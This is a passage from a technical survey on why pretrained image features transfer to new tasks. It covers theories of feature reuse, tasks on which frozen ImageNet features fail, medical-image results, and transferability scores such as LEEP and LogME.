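Several of these explanations can be true together because they concern different layers and different benefits. For each explanation, the table lists an observation it accounts for better than the others do, and whether the explanation applies to frozen features or to fine-tuning.

| Explanation | Observation it handles best | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
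| Clustering | A few examples per class are enough, though features far outnumber examples | Frozen features |
| Shared feature map | Transfer fails for distinctions that no source task required | Frozen features |
| General early layers | The first two layers suit unrelated classes almost perfectly | Both |
| Image statistics | Pretraining speeds up learning on scrambled images | Fine-tuning |
| Stable weight directions | Networks fine-tuned on different tasks can exchange leading directions | Fine-tuning |
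| Size and covariance of weights | Memorising one set of random labels speeds up memorising another | Fine-tuning |
| Related tasks | An old classifier can work on new classes with its old head | Frozen features |

For frozen features, the main competing explanations are clustering and a shared feature map, and the best-known evidence often fits both. Galanti and colleagues found that networks trained on more source classes transferred better. Their clustering theory predicts this because more classes are a larger sample of the population of classes. The shared-feature theory also predicts it, since more classes cover more directions in feature space.

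The two theories differ on deliberate choices of source classes. Choosing 100 classes to be as varied as possible violates the clustering theorem's assumption of random draws but satisfies the coverage condition better than a random choice would. The coverage theory also fits better with the finding that, at least in smaller networks, features learned on a few related bird species worked better on new birds than features learned on thousands of general classes. It depends on whether the source task required the distinctions that the target task needs.

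Neither theory predicts the result of Kornblith and colleagues' temperature experiment, in which networks with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet differed widely in accuracy on cars. In the shared-feature theory, the guarantee for a feature map depends on its source error, so these networks get about the same guarantee. A theory based only on source clusters predicts the reverse of their actual ranking on cars.

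Explanations that rely on classes or on a set of labelled tasks have difficulty with pretraining without labels, since a network that learns to fill in missing patches has neither. The explanations based on early layers and weights don't need labels, but most of the evidence for them comes from networks that continue training on the new task. Faster training barely helps a user who freezes $f$ and fits a head to 25 images, because fitting the head is already quick.

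## Which tasks do the features fail on, and can this be predicted?

If a task puts two photographs with the same feature vector in different classes, a user who freezes $f$ cannot classify both correctly, as in the teapot example.

Even a feature map that gave every image its own vector would not suit every task. With $p$ features, a linear head can reproduce every possible yes-or-no labelling of at most $p + 1$ inputs. So if a network has 2,048 features, any set of 2,050 images can be split into two groups in at least one way that no linear head can reproduce.

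Few-shot learning has a stricter limit. Suppose someone labels every image "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. A handful of labelled examples then gives no information about a new image, so the expected error is 50% whatever feature map $f$ is used. This is also the average error over all possible labellings, so a feature map that beats guessing on some of them must do worse than guessing on others. Feature reuse works because people care about only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks.

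### What a set of tasks requires

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, therefore define reuse for a stated family of tasks. They put two inputs in the same group if every task in the family gives them the same label. These groups are the coarsest description of the input that is sufficient for the family. Any sufficient description must keep the groups apart, because inputs from different groups have different labels on at least one task.

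Suppose each photograph shows one or two dogs, either poodles or beagles, in the left or right half of the picture.

| Tasks in the family | Groups that $f$ must keep apart |
|---|---|
| Name the breed | 2 |
| Name the breed; count the dogs | 4 |
| Name the breed; count the dogs; say which half they are in | 8 |
| The same three, and "is this a single poodle?" | 8 |

Adding tasks to the family never allows a coarser description and usually requires a finer one. The last task adds no groups because the breed and the count already determine its answer. Each independent yes-or-no task doubles the number of groups, so 20 such tasks require about a million groups.

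If $f$ merges groups that the family keeps apart, at least one of the tasks has no head that solves it exactly. The size of the error depends on how common the merged inputs are. If $f$ preserves only the breed, and 70% of the photographs of each breed show one dog, the best head for counting dogs always predicts "one" and is wrong 30% of the time.

Information that one task needs can be a nuisance for another. Zhao and Ting (2026), in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, give the example of a telescope's imprint on its data. A feature map that removes this imprint makes it easier to compare stars across surveys, but a later user may need the imprint to model the noise.

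### Information that a linear head cannot read

Sometimes the features contain the answer, but in a form a linear head can't use. Suppose $f$ produces two features for pictures of two objects. The first is 1 if the left object is red and 0 if it is blue, and the second does the same for the right object. The target task is to decide whether the colours match. The features determine the answer, but the matching cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. If all four cases are equally common, the best linear head has an error of 25%.

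Meng and colleagues compare this map with one that records only whether the colours match. The second map discards the colours themselves, yet a linear head on it makes no errors. So a feature map can preserve more information and still have a higher error with a linear head. A more flexible head could solve the task from the first map, but it would need more labelled examples to fit.

They also showed that recoverable information can be useless in practice. They scrambled a frozen network's features with reversible transformations, using either one transformation for all images or several different ones, and then fitted a new head without indicating which transformation applied to which image.

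| Transformations in use | None | 1, shared by all images | 2 | 4 | 8 | Varying from image to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on later tasks (%) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 34.5 | 26.8 | 18.4 | 1.5 |

Undoing the transformations restored 41.0% in every case, so they had not destroyed any information. The experiment is artificial because a frozen network applies the same function to every image.

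### Equal source accuracy, unequal reuse

To test whether any of this can be inferred from source accuracy, Meng and colleagues trained networks in pairs. One network in each pair learned only the source task, while the other also learned to predict a description of the input on which the later tasks would depend. They then discarded the heads, froze both networks and fitted new heads.

| Experiment | Gap in source accuracy (points) | Advantage of the added objective on later tasks (points) |
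|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, nine pairs, few labels | 0.36 | +17.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary classification as source task | 0.67 | +7.7 |
| Shapes3D (synthetic scenes), few labels | 0 | −3.7 |

In the first experiment, networks that performed almost equally well on the source task differed by 17 points in few-shot reuse. The size of that gap depends on the experimenters' choices, because the added objective taught the network the distinctions the later tasks needed. On Shapes3D, where the later tasks needed different distinctions, the same kind of objective made reuse worse.

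The advantage also depends on labels being scarce. In a further test with five matched pairs of runs, the added objective gained 17.2 points with 1 to 16 examples per category. With all the labels, it gained 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

Another CIFAR-100 experiment varied how much detail the networks had to learn. The 100 classes form 20 broad groups of five. Meng and colleagues added a second training target that split each broad group into one to five parts, and required all the networks to have about the same source accuracy.

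| Parts per broad group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later tasks, ResNet-18 (%) | 26.7 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 32.1 |
| Later tasks, DenseNet-121 (%) | 28.1 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 32.6 |

In both network designs, the features transferred steadily better as they preserved more detail. The gain is only about 5 points, but it is good evidence that the preserved distinctions matter, because the experimenters varied them directly while keeping source accuracy matched.

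### Overlap matters more than resemblance

Features usually lose a distinction only in part. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) calculate the error that results when a target task only partly overlaps with the learned features. Their model is a linear network, a chain of weight matrices with no non-linear steps, which predicts a number from a list $x$ of $d$ random numbers. The correct answer is $\beta_s \cdot x$ on the source task and $\beta_t \cdot x$ on the target task, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_t$ have length one and form an angle $\theta$.

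They prove that, with unlimited source data and very small starting weights, training reduces the features to a single direction. The network keeps $\beta_s \cdot x$ and discards everything else about the input. A head on frozen features can then only rescale $\beta_s \cdot x$. With $N$ labelled target examples and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, its average error is

$$\sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta}{N - 2}.$$

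The first term is the part of the target that lies outside the features, and no amount of target data removes it. The second term is small even for modest $N$, because the head has only one number to learn.

The table shows the results of their formulas for inputs of 500 numbers and $\sigma = 0.2$. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Labelled target examples | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
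| Trained from scratch | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Frozen features, $\theta$ = 30° | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Frozen features, $\theta$ = 60° | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned, $\theta$ = 30° | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned, $\theta$ = 60° | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

Negative transfer is when pretraining gives a worse result than training from scratch. When the angle between the pretraining task and the new task is 60 degrees, frozen features help with 50 examples but hurt with 250. Penalizing large head weights doesn't prevent this, because the penalty also shrinks the one useful direction. Fine-tuning is better than training from scratch when the angle is below 60 degrees and worse when it is above, but the difference disappears once there are more examples than input dimensions.

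Tahir and colleagues prove that the similarity of the source and target datasets, which people often use to judge whether reusing features will work, can be misleading. Let $\beta_s = (1, 0)$, so that the source answer is $x_1$, and measure the distance between the source and target data by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this model, the divergence equals the average squared difference between the two correct answers, divided by $2\sigma^2$.

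| Target answer | Angle | Distance between the datasets | Best possible error with frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5x_1 + 0.87x_2$ | 60° | 12.5 | 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | 90° | 25 | 1 |
| $-x_1$ | 180° | 50 | 0 |

The last task is the furthest from the source, but the features suit it perfectly because the new head only has to change a sign. Tahir and colleagues prove that for any source task, there are target tasks that use the same features and are arbitrarily far from it.

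Their proof keeps the same kind of input and changes only the correct answers. It shows that a large distance need not prevent transfer, but it doesn't cover changes in the inputs, such as from photographs to X-rays. In small non-linear networks, they found the same trade-off between overlap and the amount of target data. They could also eliminate negative transfer by training in a way that kept more features beyond those of the source task. This agrees with the earlier evidence that some source objectives discard too much.

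### Counting, position and depth

ImageNet features fail most clearly on tasks other than identifying objects. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) compared 18 ways of training a network, using 19 tasks. In the main version of the benchmark (VTAB), each task has 1,000 labelled images. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels and for one trained only on each task's 1,000 images.

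| Task (accuracy, %) | From scratch | ImageNet features, frozen | ImageNet weights, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed of cat or dog | 13.3 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Cancer in microscope images of tissue | 73.5 | 81.1 | 79.7 |
| House-number digits | 59.3 | 50.5 | 86.3 |
| Number of objects in a rendered scene | 38.5 | 40.7 | 41.8 |
| Depth in a rendered scene | 54.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 |
| Position of a black-and-white shape | 87.9 | 42.7 | 81.0 |
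| Distance to the nearest vehicle, road photographs | 36.9 | 67.7 | 75.3 |

At predicting position, a network trained on only 1,000 images was 45 percentage points more accurate than a linear head on features learned from 1.28 million images. Source training probably explains this. A teapot has the same label wherever it appears in the picture, so the loss favors features that don't vary with position, and a ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions just before the head.

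The frozen features still contained information about position. A linear head on the same features reached 75.4% on that task when trained on the full training set instead of 1,000 images. For a user with few labels, information that is hard to extract can be almost as bad as missing information.

ImageNet features did well on distances to vehicles in real photographs but badly on depth in rendered scenes, so the failure isn't a general inability to judge distance. Changing the source training can also reduce it. Adding a task without human labels, in which the network recognised how far an image had been rotated, raised the fine-tuned score on position from 81.0% to 92.5%. Combined with a larger search over fine-tuning settings, the added task raised the counting score from 78.8% to 96.2%. The large effect of the settings suggests that some apparent failures of features are failures of tuning.

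### Medical images

Medical images also differ from photographs in what matters in them. An ImageNet photograph usually has one main subject, whereas a doctor looks for small local changes, such as red dots on the retina. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) compared networks fine-tuned from ImageNet with networks trained from scratch, both on photographs of the retina. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network scores a random patient who needs a specialist above a random patient who doesn't.

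| Labelled images | Network | From scratch (%) | From ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200,000 | ResNet-50, 23.6 million weights | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| About 200,000 | Small network, 1.1 million weights | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| 5,000 | ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| 5,000 | Simple network, 8.5 million weights | 93.6 | 93.9 |

With plenty of images, pretraining added almost nothing. With 5,000 images, it added 2.4 points to the ResNet-50's score but only 0.3 to the simpler network's. Much of the benefit therefore came from compensating for a network that was too large for the task. On chest X-rays, pretraining changed the ResNet-50's score by between −1.1 and +0.6 points across five conditions, and most of these changes were within the variation between runs.

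Raghu and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks clearly reused features only in the lowest two layers or stages. They did not test frozen features with a handful of labels. On VTAB's task of detecting cancer in tissue, with 1,000 labels, frozen ImageNet features did 7.6 points better than training from scratch.

Newer general-purpose features have narrowed the gap with networks made for medicine. According to *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), DINOv3, which learned only from ordinary images, matched the specialised models BiomedCLIP and CT-CLIP on some tasks and beat them on others. It also gave the best known results for separating surgical instruments from the background in one endoscopy dataset. But it did badly on three kinds of image:

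- microscope scans of whole tissue slides
- electron microscope images, where its features lacked the fine texture needed to trace the edges of neurons
- PET scans, which show the body's metabolic activity instead of its structure.

One remedy is to pretrain on the same kind of image as the task uses, but medical collections are small. *DINOv2 for PET* (2026) compares frozen networks of a single design, pretrained on ordinary images, on radiology images (CT, MRI and ultrasound), or on PET scans. The ordinary collection has 142 million images and the radiology collection 1.35 million. The PET network uses the older DINOv2 method because DINOv3's was designed for around a billion images. A specialised feature map is therefore more relevant to the task but less broad. In the earlier case of wildlife cameras, the loss of breadth outweighed the gain in relevance.

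Astronomy has less evidence either way. Zhao and Ting conclude that many astronomical models are designed like foundation models, but comparatively few have been clearly shown to transfer to new instruments, populations and tasks.

### When a better ImageNet network does not help

A user who can't test many networks might choose the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy, which Kornblith and colleagues found worked well on 12 datasets when the networks shared a training recipe. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) points out that all 12 datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The table covers networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

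| Dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in automatic camera pictures | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Eye disease in diabetics | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Better ImageNet networks gave clear gains only on the first two datasets. The satellite result is uninformative because nearly every network scored about 99%. The eye-disease scores still had room to improve. Stronger random changes to the colour and shape of the training images raised them by 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than switching to any newer network did.

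These numbers compare pretrained networks after fine-tuning, so they don't measure whether pretraining helps. Kornblith and colleagues also averaged over 12 datasets, which removes noise that remains in single-dataset correlations. But Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation when they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with their own procedure, so the procedure doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ.

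Visual similarity to ImageNet was again a poor guide. Photographs of leaves look much more like ImageNet than images of fluorescent proteins do, yet ImageNet accuracy mattered more for the proteins. With the network design held fixed, pretraining on CLIP's larger and more varied collection improved results on some tasks (the animals, proteins and cassava leaves).

### Predicting from other tasks

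A network's results on a varied set of other tasks predict its performance on a new task better than its ImageNet accuracy does. Fang and colleagues tried to predict each network's score on one practical dataset from its ImageNet accuracy and its average score on the other practical datasets. Including the average score improved the predictions for every dataset except the satellite images.

Zhai and colleagues tested how well two collections of tasks predict which networks will do well on another task. For each task, they ranked 16 networks by accuracy and compared this ranking with the networks' average performance on a collection's remaining tasks. Kendall's rank correlation between the two was 0.76 for VTAB and 0.70 for Visual Decathlon, which consists mostly of ordinary photographs. With no ties, a correlation of 0.76 means that 88% of pairs of networks are ordered the same way in both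 rankings. However, some of the 16 networks did worse than training from scratch, so ranking them is easier than choosing between good networks.

This kind of prediction requires no labels from the new task, but it predicts only which network will do best, not whether any will do well enough.

### Scores computed from a few target labels

Researchers have also designed scores that use labelled target examples without a full round of training. LEEP (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) uses the old head, which the user would normally discard. For each target image $x$, let $q_c(x)$ be the probability that the old head gives to source class $c$. The calculation has three steps.

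1. Run all $N$ labelled target images through the old network and record the probabilities $q_c(x_i)$.
2. Estimate how often each source class goes with each target label $y$:

$$\hat P(y \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} q_c(x_i)}{\sum_{i} q_c(x_i)}.$$

3. Predict each target label by way of the source classes, and average the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

$$\mathrm{LEEP} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log \sum_c \hat P(y_i \mid c)\, q_c(x_i).$$

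The best possible score is 0. Suppose the source classes are "wolf" and "fox", and the target task is to tell huskies from corgis, with two labelled photos of each. The old head gives each husky photo a 90% probability of being a wolf and each corgi photo an 80% probability of being a fox. The total probability for "wolf" is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2. The huskies contribute 1.8 of this, so $\hat P(\text{husky} \mid \text{wolf}) = 1.8/2.2 = 0.82$. Similarly, $\hat P(\text{husky} \mid \text{fox}) = 0.2/1.8 = 0.11$.

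For a photograph of a husky, the predicted probability of the label "husky" is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.75. The correct label for a corgi also gets 0.75, so the score is $\log 0.75 \approx -0.29$. If the old head had assigned 50% to wolf and 50% to fox for every photograph, the score would have been $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$.

LEEP is quick because it trains nothing, but it has two weaknesses for few-shot reuse. It needs a classifier over source classes, which networks such as DINOv3 don't have. It is also unreliable when labels are few and source classes are many. For example, a useless network might assign each image at random to one of 1,000 source classes with complete confidence. With 25 labelled images, there is a 74% chance that they all land in different source classes. Each occupied source class then goes with exactly one target label, and the network gets a perfect score of 0.

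LogME, a score from 2021, works from the features and doesn't need the old head. As in ridge regression, it turns each target class into a column $y$ of ones and zeros, and it asks how probable that column is when the head's weights $w$ are random:

$$\log p(y \mid F) = \log \int p(y \mid F, w)\, p(w)\, dw,$$

where $F$ holds the features of the labelled examples. Both probabilities inside the integral are bell curves, one for the label noise and one for the weights, and the method chooses their widths to make the result as large as possible. The score is the average over classes, divided by $N$.

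Averaging over all heads matters when there are 2,048 features and 25 images, because the best head then fits the labels perfectly for almost any $f$, so its fit is little evidence that the features suit the task. The average is high only if a large share of plausible heads produce the right labels. The chosen widths also determine the ridge penalty $\lambda$, so the user gets a head without holding out images to tune $\lambda$.

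Li and colleagues found that target collapse correlates with the accuracy of linear heads, so it can also serve as a score. With five images per class, the spread within a class can only be estimated roughly, and with one image it cannot be estimated at all.

### How far to trust the scores

All of these scores describe features before fine-tuning, so a user who plans to fine-tune could choose the wrong network even with a perfect prediction of frozen accuracy. In the VTAB results, a network from an image generator averaged 42.5% with a linear head on frozen features, and one trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images averaged 40.0%. After fine-tuning, the first averaged 35.3% and the second 51.1%. Rankings with frozen features and after fine-tuning agreed least on the specialised tasks and on those about position, counting and depth, where predicting failure would be most useful.

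Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, proposes two factors that predict transfer between language tasks. The feature overlap rate measures how much of the target task's representation lies in the directions that the source task produced. This is close to the overlap that Tahir and colleagues study. The effective task complexity measures how many hidden subtasks the target contains and how evenly they occur. Gao proves a PAC-Bayes bound on the target error that depends on both factors, and finds that the harmful effects of both are smaller in larger models.

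On six pairs of source and target tasks from GLUE, the two factors together explained over 80% of the variation in target error, while standard distances between the datasets did not explain it. This supports the view that overlap matters more than resemblance, but six pairs are very few. If the analysis had one data point per pair, two factors unrelated to target error would explain 40% of the variation on average, and more than 80% about one time in eleven.

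A user with five labelled images of each of five classes can also test the features. They can leave out one image, fit the head to the other 24, check its answer on that image, and repeat for all 25. If the true accuracy is 60%, the estimate will typically be off by about 10 points. That is too rough to choose between two good networks, but it is enough to identify features that carry almost no information about the task, since their score would stay near the 20% expected from guessing.
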